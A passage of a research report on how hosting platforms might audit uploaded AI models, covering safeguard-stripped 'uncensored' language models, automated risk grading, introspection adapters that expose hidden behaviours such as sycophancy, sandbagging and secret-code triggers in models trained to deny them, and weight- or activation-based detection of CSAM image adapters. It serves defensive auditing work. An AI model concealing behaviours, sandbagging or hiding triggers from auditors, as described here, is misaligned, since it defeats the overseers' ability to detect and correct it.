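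Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, collected 17,104 language models and linked each to the models and datasets it came from. They then trained a neural network to infer labels for unknown models from the labels of their relatives. This can work even when a model has almost no description, as long as its maker names a parent model or a dataset. On models with known labels, the method's precision and recall were both about 99%, compared with 83% and 74% for keyword matching. But those labels came largely from the makers' own descriptions, so the method would probably do worse when makers conceal a model's origins.

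One count put the number of "uncensored" models at 11,598 by July 2025. This figure includes models that never had safety training as well as those that lost it, so it isn't a count of removed safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories that matched keywords associated with removing safeguards. Stokel-Walker reported 6,500 models in July 2026, counting only those with particular tags. These totals differ too much in what they include to show a trend.

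Two of these studies also tested whether the models behaved as expected. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The models classed as uncensored answered 69% of the requests without refusing, and the others answered 23%. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

At the average rates Lin and colleagues found, an uncensored model would answer about 38 of 55 harmful prompts, and an ordinary model about 13. A short automated test should therefore identify many models whose safeguards are gone, even if their pages don't mention it. But because ordinary models also comply with some harmful requests, the platform has to decide how much compliance is too much.

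These counts don't measure how people use the models. WYSU (2026) reports that people run the models on their own computers, where the developers can't monitor their use. 10a Labs looked for indirect evidence in public software on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

### RiskRubric

RiskRubric.ai is an attempt to grade language models in bulk. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (September 2025) introduced it as a project led by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, and Noma Security, whose software automates the tests. Each model gets more than 1,000 prompts that test reliability and more than 200 adversarial prompts that test security. The assessment also covers privacy and harmful content, and includes a code scan and a documentation review.

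The results go into six scores from 0 to 100, which together produce an overall score and a grade from A to F. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, gives the original weights:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Security | 25% |
| Reliability | 20% |
| Privacy | 20% |
| Transparency | 15% |
| Safety | 15% |
| Reputation | 5% |

If the overall score is a simple weighted average, a model with 20 for safety and 90 for everything else gets 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 90 = 79.5. That is above 75, which Hugging Face suggests as a possible minimum for companies choosing a model. A hosting platform would do better to look at the safety score separately, since good documentation doesn't make up for helping with fraud.

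Coverage is a bigger problem. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reported in August 2025 that RiskRubric.ai covered more than 40 models, refreshed monthly. A September press release, *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard*, claimed that it covered hundreds, focusing on those businesses use most. Hugging Face's announcement says the site hosted more than 500,000 models, but Protect AI had already scanned 1.41 million repositories there by April. Even 900 graded models would be less than 0.1% of those repositories.

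The graded models had a median score of 81, and 54% earned an A or a B. These results are useful to a company choosing among well-known models, some of which aren't on Hugging Face, but they are very weak evidence about the typical upload from an unknown account.

In June 2026, Catteddu announced a second version that would let several organisations run their own tests under common rules, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. A model's "confidence index" rises with the number of organisations that test it. Testers have to keep the raw results for audit and get reasonably stable scores when they repeat a test. Using several testers should help catch one tester's mistakes and could increase the number of models graded. But the new version also covers AI agents and the servers that connect models to outside tools, so some of the extra capacity will go to those instead of uploaded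 models. The alliance planned to launch the new version in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether the launch took place.

### Mistakes by the grader

The simplest grader is a list of phrases. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 phrases that models use when they refuse. This is fast, but it can count nonsense as compliance, so they also had two language models score how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 5. The two graders' average scores were 4.24 and 4.18 for the uncensored models, and 1.94 and 1.76 for the others.

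The close agreement supports the comparison between the two groups, but it doesn't show that the graders were right about individual answers. Two graders can give the same average score while disagreeing about many answers, and they can also make the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues chose these graders because earlier research had found that both model families agreed closely with people. Graders that agree with people in one study may not do so under another platform's rules, so a platform should have people check a sample of answers from its own tests.

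*DataShield* (2026) repeats its safety tests with a second AI judge, citing evidence that such judges differ substantially in reliability. *aiXamine* (2025) adds that a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" is often too crude, and that automated graders commonly miss harm that depends on context. For example, a request for someone's work address may be harmless in one conversation and part of a stalking attempt in another.

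Even a good grader creates work for people. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a harmless model that gives 1,000 answers will get about ten false flags, and almost every such model will get at least one. A platform therefore can't reject a model for a single flag. If the platform tested 2,500 models a day and had people spend a minute on each flagged answer, the false flags alone would take about 52 eight-hour shifts each day.

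If the grader detects only 80% of prohibited answers, the upper bound on the model's rate of such answers after n clean results rises from about 3/n to 3.75/n.

Adaptive red teaming can make grading errors worse because it searches for prompts that get a high score. Some prompts score high because the model broke the rules, and others because the grader scored the answer wrongly. A longer search has more chances to find both kinds. People need to read the reported violations, even if they no longer have to read every answer.

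### Auditing agents and introspection adapters

An auditing agent has to look for behaviour that nobody has described to it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly promoting a country's interests, and was further trained to deny it when questioned. The agent chats with a model, uses any auditing tools the researchers provide, and lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers averaged the results over 16 runs for each model.

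Their own tool is a LoRA adapter that makes a model describe what it has learned. To build one, the researchers start with a base model M and fine-tune many copies, each with a known behaviour. For instance, one copy might act as a car mechanic who downplays safety problems. They then train a single introspection adapter A to work with all the copies, by minimising

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)]

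Here Δᵢ is the weight change that gave copy i its behaviour, x is a general question about whether the model does anything unusual, and y is a correct description of the behaviour. The expression p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A) is the probability that the combined model gives that description, and E is the average over copies and questions. Only A changes during this training. Since the same A has to work with hundreds of different copies, memorising one description wouldn't help. A second stage of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

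With this adapter, the auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The best earlier method that examines a model's internals reached 44%. Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

These are good results for models trained to deny their behaviour, but they would be hard to use for moderation. The agent gets ten guesses about a model with one planted behaviour, so even a successful list may contain nine wrong guesses. The developers also trained the test models to resist ordinary questioning but not this adapter, and an uploader who expected the adapter to be used might prepare a model differently.

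In an experiment especially relevant to unknown triggers, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a secret code but behave normally in plain language. Ordinary test prompts would reveal nothing. Software used the adapter's answers to make five guesses about each model, and for seven of the nine, at least one guess identified the missing refusals. The average success rate over five runs was 57.8%. The adapter never mentioned the code, but a moderator wouldn't need to know about it to decide to examine the model more closely.

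The adapter works less well when a model has many hidden behaviours. One test model had 52 behaviours that exploited flaws in an automated scoring system. It described 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never described the aim that connected them.

False positives are a serious weakness. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often produces false reports of behaviours like those in its training examples, especially when they apply it to the unmodified base model. In a test for "sandbagging" (deliberately hiding an ability), 33.0% of answers from two sandbagging models described something of the kind, as did 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. The adapter can help an investigator decide what to check, but its answer isn't enough to justify removing a model.

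A platform would also need an adapter for each base model it wanted to cover, and the main adapter required about 600 specially trained copies of its base model. Applying an adapter to other models from the same base takes little compute. The method works better on larger models. In one family, the rate of correct descriptions for behaviours similar to the training examples rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. The method doesn't work directly on an image generator, which can't answer questions in words.

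### Computing time and the limits of prompting

Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every language model on Hugging Face, because each takes at least ten minutes to install. That is reasonable for a university team facing hundreds of thousands of models, but a large platform could use many more machines. At ten minutes each, installing 2,500 new models a day would take about 417 machine-hours, or 18 machines. Installing the 3.2 million models already on the site would take 200 machines about 111 days.

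Running the tests costs extra. If a platform ran all 12,538 prompts used by Han and Takahashi on each of 2,500 models a day, it would have to generate and grade about 31 million answers daily. It could use far fewer prompts, but it would miss rarer behaviour. Adaptive tests are harder to speed up because each round depends on the previous round's scores.

Intensive testing tends to cover few models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates for just four models how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

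More machines wouldn't solve the problem of hidden trigger words. Even at one image per second, one machine would need about 138 days to try every five-letter string on a single adapter. Feedback can guide the search only if a near miss changes the output slightly, which doesn't happen when a trigger works only if it is exactly right. Introspection adapters avoid this search for language models, but they report too many nonexistent behaviours to replace it.

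Automation also doesn't remove the legal barrier to testing for CSAM, because the test still generates the image even if software grades and deletes it. Kale and colleagues say that reliably detecting harmful prompts and outputs with so little lawful access to examples is another open problem.

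## Experiments that read a model's internal responses without producing images

Two research groups have used the intermediate results of denoising to identify what people had trained image models to draw, without generating a picture. One method checks for one subject at a time, such as a particular celebrity, and needs a few pictures of that subject. The other needs no pictures, and its developers were able to test it on real CSAM adapters.

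### Comparing a model's errors with its base model's

Yuan and colleagues call their method PAIA, for Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing. It relies on the task that diffusion models train on, predicting noise.

Suppose a platform suspects that an unlabelled adapter draws the cartoon dog. The software takes an existing picture of the dog, adds random noise and has the base model predict that noise. It then repeats the prediction with the adapter loaded. Because the software added the noise itself, it can measure the error in both predictions. An adapter trained on the dog should improve the prediction for dog pictures and make little difference for pictures of teapots.

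Yuan and colleagues call the difference between the two errors the calibrated error:

L(t) = E[ ‖ε_W′(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖² ]

Here z_t is the compressed picture with noise added up to step t, p is the encoded prompt, and ε is the noise. The base model, with weights W, predicts ε_W, and the fine-tuned model, with weights W′, predicts ε_W′. E is the average over the example pictures. If the base model's error on a dog picture is 0.20 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.15, the difference is −0.05. For a teapot, both errors might be about 0.20, so the difference would be near zero. The subtraction is needed because some pictures, such as those with a plain white background, are easy for any model.

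The subtraction also means that PAIA's score measures what the fine-tuning changed, while Yuan and colleagues want to know whether a model can generate a subject. If the base model already draws a famous actor well, an adapter that adds nothing to this ability should score as clean, even though a user who loads the two together can still generate the actor. PAIA is therefore better evidence of what someone trained the adapter on than of everything the adapter can produce.

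### Coping with an unknown prompt

The formula includes a prompt, and the auditor usually doesn't know the right one. Yuan and colleagues reduce this problem by treating the early and late steps of generation differently.

In the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, the model determines the picture's overall structure. The calibrated error separates subjects best at this stage, but it also depends most on the prompt. In the late steps the model fills in textures, so the error depends less on the prompt and separates subjects less well.

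The prompt's influence fades because of how cross-attention works. Suppose a position in the picture gives one word a weight of s, where the weights of all the words add up to 1. How easily a change in the prompt can shift that weight depends on s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 and zero when s is 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues measured the attention weights during generation and found that they became more concentrated towards the end, so this term shrank. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the prompt's influence, but it doesn't prove that the influence fades, because the limit includes a second term that doesn't shrink. The second term remains because a word with all the attention still contributes its own information.

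Their solution is to leave out the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers in the early half of the process, because the prompt enters the model through those layers. The software still applies the adapter's other changes, and in the late half it applies all of them. This improved accuracy in most of their comparisons. An automatic caption of the example picture then worked almost as well as the original training prompt, and an empty prompt was only slightly worse.

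### Deciding with an outlier detector

The software still needs a threshold for deciding whether an error is low enough. Many model pages have too few pictures of the subject to learn that threshold from, so PAIA instead learns what the errors look like for subjects the adapter was not trained on.

PAIA computes the errors at several steps for a set of irrelevant pictures and gives them to an Isolation Forest, a standard program for finding unusual data. The program repeatedly cuts the data at random places, and a point far from the others takes fewer cuts to separate than one in the middle. If the errors for the dog pictures are easy to separate from those for the irrelevant pictures, PAIA concludes that the model has learned the dog.

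Yuan and colleagues give the number of irrelevant pictures as 100 in one place and 200 in another, but the discrepancy probably matters little, since using more than 120 brought no significant improvement. The choice of detector matters much more. On the celebrity models, the Isolation Forest reached 92% accuracy and two alternatives reached 89% and 90%, but two others reached only 53% and 64%. An outlier detector can also flag a picture for the wrong reason, because it picks up cases where an adapter makes the predictions unusually bad as well as cases where it makes them unusually good.

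### PAIA's accuracy

Yuan and colleagues first tested PAIA on models they had trained themselves from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 celebrities and ten cartoon characters. Some models learned one subject, and others learned two or three. The researchers report 320 models in all, though the groups they describe add up to 240.

They compared PAIA with six prompt-and-output tests, which combined three ways of choosing prompts with two ways of recognising the subject in the resulting images. The simplest took its prompts from automatic captions. UnlearnDiff and PEZ, two existing search programs, instead adjusted the wording to bring the subject out. One recogniser was a classifier trained on pictures of the subjects, and the other was CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. These are the results for the celebrity models:

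| Source of prompts | Image recogniser | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Classifier | 53% | 100% | 6% | 75 |
| Captions | CLIP | 57% | 64% | 32% | 76 |
| UnlearnDiff | Classifier | 58% | 55% | 92% | 2,010 |
| UnlearnDiff | CLIP | 51% | 51% | 98% | 1,560 |
| PEZ | Classifier | 75% | 75% | 76% | 1,162 |
| PEZ | CLIP | 59% | 56% | 80% | 933 |
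| PAIA | None | 92% | 90% | 94% | 54 or 483 |

PAIA was 92% accurate, compared with 75% for the best prompt search. The classifier had recognised 89.2% of real celebrity photographs, so part of the difference probably comes from its trouble with generated ones. None of the six tests used a human reviewer, who might have recognised faces that the software missed. PAIA's precision and recall imply that it wrongly reported a celebrity in about 10% of the cases where the model hadn't learned that person.

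For the cartoon models, the table in *What Lurks Within* gives PAIA a precision of 86% and a recall of 100%, while the text gives 89% and 94%. Each pair is consistent with an accuracy of 91% or 92%, so the two pairs may come from different runs. PAIA also did well on models whose trigger words were unrelated to the subject. Its accuracy on these models was 94% for celebrities, compared with 82% for the best prompt search.

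Yuan and colleagues then tried PAIA on 690 adapters that other people had uploaded to Civitai. They tested each one with ten pictures of its subject and ten unrelated pictures.

| Subject | Adapters | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 91.8% | 93.9% |

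The celebrity percentages correspond to 162 correct detections out of 174 and nine false alarms in 174 tests with unrelated pictures. This is impressive for adapters that strangers trained in many different ways. But Yuan and colleagues chose the most downloaded adapters, which probably reproduce their subjects better than average. They also chose only adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which few of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues use. Many of the mistakes involved closely related subjects, such as two characters from the same film, so a platform looking for one actress could get a false alarm from an adapter trained on her co-star.

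### What the two times mean

Checking a new adapter for one subject takes 483 seconds, of which about 429 are spent on the irrelevant pictures. The software can save those results and reuse them when it checks the same adapter for another subject, which then takes 54 seconds.

For a single subject, PAIA is about two to four times faster than the prompt searches but slower than the simple caption tests. Yuan and colleagues describe it as 18 to 40 times faster than the alternatives, which is roughly true only of the 54-second figure.

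At 2,500 uploads a day, checking each adapter for one person with PAIA would take about 14 machines like theirs, compared with 27 to 58 for prompt search. For 1,000 people, the first 429 seconds add little to the total, and PAIA would need about 1,600 machines, compared with at least 27,000 for prompt search. That is still a lot of hardware to protect 1,000 people, and newer base models would probably take longer because they are larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

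PAIA seems better suited to a victim's request. Someone who fears that an adapter has been trained to depict them could give a platform ten ordinary photographs of themselves. For 63,288 adapters, the number Africa and colleagues surveyed, processing the irrelevant pictures would take about 314 machine-days, but the platform would only need to do this once. Each person's search would then take about 40 machine-days, or less than an hour on 1,000 machines. A 5% false positive rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms per search, so the platform would need a second check, such as generating ordinary portraits from the flagged adapters and comparing the faces.

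PAIA creates no images, but it requires the auditor to have existing images of the target. This prevents platforms from using it to check models for CSAM, which they generally can't lawfully hold for this purpose. A hotline could use PAIA only by examining the platforms' uploaded models itself or arranging secure access to its images. PAIA's tests also covered only recognisable characters, people and fictional worlds, whereas abuse imagery is a broad category.

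### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues start from pure noise, so they don't need pictures. Noise is a normal input for a diffusion model and contains nothing illegal. They call the method Gaussian probing because the noise consists of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

The auditor loads the adapter into its base model, draws random noise and starts denoising without a descriptive prompt. At each of 30 steps, the software records the activations in a few chosen layers. It repeats this from many random starts and averages the results. A classifier trained on adapters of known types then uses the averages to predict the new adapter's type.

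If hₜ(Δ; ν) is the list of activations at step t when adapter Δ starts from noise ν, the average over the T steps is

H̄(Δ; ν) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(Δ; ν)

and the average over m random starts is

Ψ̂(Δ) = (1/m) Σᵢ H̄(Δ; νᵢ)

This final list of numbers, Ψ̂(Δ), is the adapter's fingerprint. For example, with one activation, two starts and three steps, the first run might give 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the second 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The runs then average 0.4 and 0.6, and the fingerprint is their mean, 0.5.

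An adapter changes how the model processes every input, even when nobody asks for the adapter's subject, so the model's response to noise can reveal something about that subject. The cartoon-dog adapter probably pushes an unprompted model slightly towards dogs, or at least towards flat colours and thick outlines. This shift might be barely detectable in one run, but averaging over hundreds of runs can make it clear.

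Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the average approaches a fixed value as the number of starts grows. They also prove that a suitable classifier will eventually be right if the fingerprints of harmful and harmless adapters are clearly separated. They don't prove that the fingerprints are separated, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

The fingerprint has the same length for every adapter of a given base model, so it is easier to compare than raw weights, which differ in rank and in the layers they change. The choice of layers to record still matters, because some adapters change only the text encoder, and recording the denoising network alone missed these. Adding the text encoder raised recall by 28 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

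Other researchers have improved similar methods by adjusting the random inputs to get the clearest possible signal. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to, because the adjusted inputs might lead a model to generate CSAM, and making the adjustment might count as intent to generate it.

Whether an unfinished run counts as generating an image also matters. A completed denoising run leaves a compressed picture in memory, and viewing it then takes only the decoder. Suriyakumar told Zewe, in the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, that the researchers never run the model all the way to the end. A platform would need to make sure its own version also stops early, since the method's legal advantage depends on it.

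The amount of computing is reasonable. Testing a model from 512 random starts takes about as much as generating up to 512 pictures without decoding them. At one start per second, 2,500 uploads a day would need about 15 machines running continuously, and nobody would have to look at any images.

### Subject matter or training habits

Before turning to CSAM, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether Gaussian probing could distinguish adapters trained on adult sexual content from those trained on ordinary pictures. They trained 1,000 adapters of each class, with randomly chosen training settings, and compared the method with a classifier that used a compressed version of the raw weights.

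When the researchers split the adapters at random into training and test groups, both methods were almost perfect. They regard this as an upper limit that real uploads would not reach. The result is slightly surprising, because the possible settings included one training step on one picture, which should leave an adapter nearly unchanged.

A random split is a fairly easy test because adapters trained on the same collection of pictures appear in both the training and test groups, so a classifier can do well by recognising the collection. The researchers therefore trained the classifiers without the adapters made from one collection of ordinary pictures and one of sexual pictures, then tested the classifiers on those adapters. Both methods still worked well. Raw weights did better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing did better for SDXL.

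Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell apart adapters from every pair of collections, and the results weaken the case for raw weights. A method that responds only to whether the content is sexual should separate an ordinary collection from a sexual one but perform close to chance on two ordinary collections. Gaussian probing did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Raw weights separated the collections regardless of class, so they partly reflected which dataset each adapter was trained on. For SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to respond to both the dataset and whether the content was sexual.

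This is good evidence that the raw-weight classifier relied on more than sexual content, but some of the extra information may be relevant, since two collections of ordinary pictures can differ in subject and a classifier can correctly detect that. Gaussian probing also detected such differences in a separate experiment, when Africa and colleagues reran it on harmless adapters as a comparison for their own analysis of weights. It distinguished seven kinds of subject with an AUROC of 0.986, people's apparent age with 0.967, and animal genera with 0.860. Each adapter had one narrow subject, which may explain why the differences were so much easier to detect.

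Classifiers can use another shortcut on real uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected SDXL adapters from Civitai and found that makers of sexual adapters tended to use a higher rank (a median of 64, compared with 32 for the others) and a median learning rate twice as high. These settings suggest larger changes to the weights. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one given the raw weights, so the raw-weight classifier may have learned hobbyists' training choices more than the content of their pictures.

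At first the shortcut did no visible harm, with an AUROC of 0.920 for raw weights and 0.924 for Gaussian probing. When the test adapters no longer differed in this superficial way, the AUROC fell to 0.832 for raw weights and rose slightly to 0.943 for Gaussian probing. A platform should prefer the method that still works without the shortcut, because people can change how they train adapters without changing what the adapters draw.

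The number of adapters in this experiment is uncertain. Suriyakumar and colleagues give a total of 1,118, but their two classes, 493 ordinary and 525 sexual, add up to 1,018. Their table of training settings includes data from 508 and 547 adapters, which fits neither total. The 1,118 is probably a typing error, though that wouldn't explain the table. The discrepancy is too small to account for the difference between the methods.

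### The test on CSAM adapters

For the main experiment, authorised organisations gave Suriyakumar and colleagues access to adapters specialised for generating CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. The researchers did not possess these adapters or handle any abuse images, and they withheld where the adapters came from. For comparison, they used around 1,000 ordinary and adult sexual adapters from Civitai.

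Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter for all three base models. The raw-weight classifier did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 when separating CSAM adapters from the others. It had very many inputs and few training examples, which makes it easy for a classifier to learn accidental patterns.

Zewe describes this as 100 percent accuracy in identifying the CSAM adapters. The figure is recall, meaning that the method flagged every CSAM adapter, but it also flagged some adapters with other labels. The highest false positive rate was for FLUX, where the method classified 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of adult adapters as CSAM adapters.

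The caption to the error chart seems to say the opposite, giving a false positive rate of 2–4% for adult adapters and under 1% for ordinary ones. But the figure for ordinary adapters covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so both statements can be true if the pattern was reversed for FLUX. Someone may also have swapped the two FLUX figures.

FLUX may have been harder because the researchers used only four random starts for it, compared with 512 for the other two. FLUX is much larger, and security restrictions limited how much computing they could do with the CSAM adapters. Other things being equal, an average of four is about 11 times noisier than an average of 512. The method still found all 74 adapters, and more starts might reduce the false alarms.

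Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some adapters labelled as adult content may have had CSAM in their training data. They chose the labels from names, descriptions, user reports and an automatic check of the sample pictures, all of which can be wrong. An investigator can't check a label by generating images, and the training pictures are usually unavailable. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be correct detections, in which case the measured false positive rate for adult adapters is too high. Undetected CSAM adapters among the Civitai examples could also have trained the classifier to label similar ones as harmless.

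The small number of CSAM adapters is a more serious limitation. With 18 adapters, each round of the experiment trained the classifier on about 13 and tested it on three or four. The classifier found all 18, but its true recall could still be noticeably below 100%.

The CSAM adapters may also resemble one another in ways that have nothing to do with abuse. They came through authorised organisations, while the others came from Civitai. If a few people made most of the CSAM adapters, a random split would put the same makers' work in both the training and test groups, and the classifier could recognise their software or habits. The earlier experiments make this less likely for Gaussian probing than for raw weights, but they didn't involve CSAM. A stronger test would leave out every adapter from one maker or source, as the researchers did with whole datasets of adult content. They may have had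 too few adapters to do this, and publishing the adapters' origins could help people find them.

Even so, this is much better evidence than a proxy experiment, because the adapters were real and the method had to distinguish them from adult sexual content, the hardest comparison. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the results as evidence that the classes are separable in these data, and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

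### Using Gaussian probing on a platform

Gaussian probing avoids PAIA's need for abuse images, but its classifier must still be trained on real CSAM adapters, which are also difficult to obtain lawfully. Most platforms would have to get a trained classifier from an organisation with the necessary access. Suriyakumar and colleagues expect that some organisations might begin using the method in partnership with Thorn, and they ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately so that users can fix it before it is published.

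Each base model also needs its own classifier, because layers and activations differ between models. When a new image generator becomes popular, there may be no confirmed CSAM adapters yet to train a classifier on. Offenders could use the generator for months before anyone had enough examples.

The method detects only direct harmful specialisation. The experiments didn't test whether it can detect a model's ability to combine ordinary pictures of children with adult content. Zewe reports that the researchers next want to test a larger set of adapters and find out whether the method works on base models. Base models would be harder to assess because they have no earlier version to serve as a reference and there are far fewer of them to learn from.

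None of the legal obstacles apply to lawful adult content. A platform could train the classifier on its own collection and use it to correct uploaders' labels. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that many adapters labelled as ordinary are specialised for sexual content. A wrong label on a lawful adapter is also easier to correct than a mistaken accusation of making a CSAM model.

### Activation differences in language models

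Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea on language models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave a base model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each token position.

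Software can translate this difference, a list of numbers, into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the passages had nothing to do with baking. The researchers also added the difference back to the model's activations as it wrote, which made its answers resemble the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats wrote something about cat coffee.

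The experiment covered 33 models with known training, based on seven original models. A language-model agent received the related words and some of the altered answers, could ask the models five questions, and then described what it thought the training had been about. Another language model graded the descriptions. The agent identified at least the general subject for 30 of the 33 models (91%). The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

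Identifying the general subject is a fairly lenient standard. For one group of models, an answer met it by naming the topic of the false facts, even if it got none of the facts right. The agent gave a largely complete description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that only chatted.

Unlike Gaussian probing, this method needs no labelled examples of harmful models, and it gives its answer in words that a moderator can read. Part of its success depends on generating text, but the agent still identified the general subject for 82% of models without the five extra questions. There is no equally direct way to turn an image generator's activations into words, and converting them into a picture would produce the kind of output these experiments are meant to avoid.

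Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do slightly better by always keeping a cake-related component in its activations, even when the text is about something else. When the researchers removed this component, the models did worse on their training data, and two of the three did better on unrelated text. The traces were much weaker when the training data was more varied, and broad training to make a model good at conversation left little or no trace.

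They therefore warn that narrowly trained models are a poor substitute for realistic ones in safety research, because they are too easy to read. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' output probabilities instead of their activations, repeats this concern and describes a harder case, in which teams of human auditors looked for 52 hidden biases in one model and some failed after tens of hours. The warning is less discouraging for a hosting platform, since many uploads are narrowly trained. An adapter trained on 200 pictures of one person, for example, should leave a clear trace.

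More recent work tries to get fuller descriptions from the same differences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a model trained to put activations into words. Each test model had learned to conceal a secret word, and the method named the word for most of them. It could often identify the word from the tokens that refer to the assistant, which are the same in every conversation, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to generate any output.

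In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with hidden behaviours and, as a control, trained matching models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The harmless models also produced two of the results that had looked like successful detections, so those tests had detected something about the training other than the harm, as the raw-weight classifier had when it recognised datasets. They also found that comparing activations works only if the hidden behaviour leaves a trace on ordinary text, and that no method they tried, whether it used activations, outputs or weights, worked against every form of concealment.

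## Experiments that read an adapter's purpose and origin from its weights

Gaussian probing and similar methods require loading each adapter into its base model and running it. An auditor can instead analyse the weights in the uploaded file on an ordinary processor, without running the model. The weights can indicate what an adapter was trained on and which earlier model an upload came from.

### The direction an adapter adds

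Africa and colleagues start from the correction that a LoRA adapter makes to a weight matrix, ΔW = BA. Any such matrix is a sum of simpler pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition. Each piece measures how far the layer's input points in direction v and adds a proportional amount of direction u to the output. The number σ is the piece's strength. The strongest piece comes first, and its output direction, u₁, is called the leading left singular vector.

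To explain why u₁ should reveal an adapter's subject, Africa and colleagues use a simplified adapter with only one piece:

ΔW = γwaᵀ

Here a is the cue that the adapter responds to, w is the direction it adds, and γ sets the strength. For an input x, the correction is ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w, where the number aᵀx measures how well x matches the cue. In the cartoon-dog adapter, the cue might be a trigger word and w might push the picture towards the dog. The correction lies along w for every input, so u₁ is w scaled to length 1.

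For example, let w = (3, 4), a = (2, 1) and γ = 1. Then ΔW has the rows (6, 3) and (8, 4). Both columns are multiples of (3, 4), so u₁ is (3, 4) divided by its length of 5, or (0.6, 0.8). If someone makes the adapter ten times stronger, the rows become (60, 30) and (80, 40). The strength σ₁ rises from about 11.2 to 112, but u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8). Changing the cue a to (0, 1) gives the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), and u₁ stays the same. In this simple model, neither the adapter's strength nor its trigger word affects u₁.

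Real adapters have several pieces, so the result holds only approximately. If the strongest piece exceeds the next in strength by g, and the matrix undergoes a small change of size ε, the sine of the angle by which u₁ moves is at most ε/(g − ε), provided ε is less than g/2. With strengths of 10 and 2 and a change of size 1, that is 1/7, or about 8 degrees. But if the two strongest pieces are nearly equal, a small change can swap their order. As a result, u₁ may reflect only one subject of an adapter that teaches two, or only one of two adapters that a user has merged.

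The input direction v₁ is a worse guide than u₁ because LoRA training starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers. Africa and colleagues show that the first training step points the output side of the correction exactly along w, while the random A distorts the cue side. In their experiments, a classifier using v₁ had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.979 for u₁.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the software extracts u₁ from 16 cross-attention matrices and joins the results into one list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier then learns which lists go with which subjects. The calculation takes little compute because the software can first reduce each correction to an r-by-r matrix, so for a rank-32 adapter it decomposes only a 32-by-32 matrix.

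### Recognising subjects and ages

Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adapters in seven categories: 300 on computer-generated faces of adults, youths and children, 300 on genera from a nature database, 100 each on birds, scenes and objects, 47 on textures, and ten on land seen from above. They chose the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random for each adapter.

The classifier distinguished the seven categories with an AUROC of 0.976. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, the AUROC fell to 0.50. When the classifier had to choose a single category for each adapter, its accuracy averaged 76% across the categories. Most of its errors came from confusing similar subjects, such as birds and scenes.

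A classifier did about as well as chance when trained to predict the rank, learning rate or optimiser from u₁, which by construction excludes the size of the weight changes. This is encouraging, because the raw-weight classifier that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seems to have relied on that size, which varies with hobbyists' training habits.

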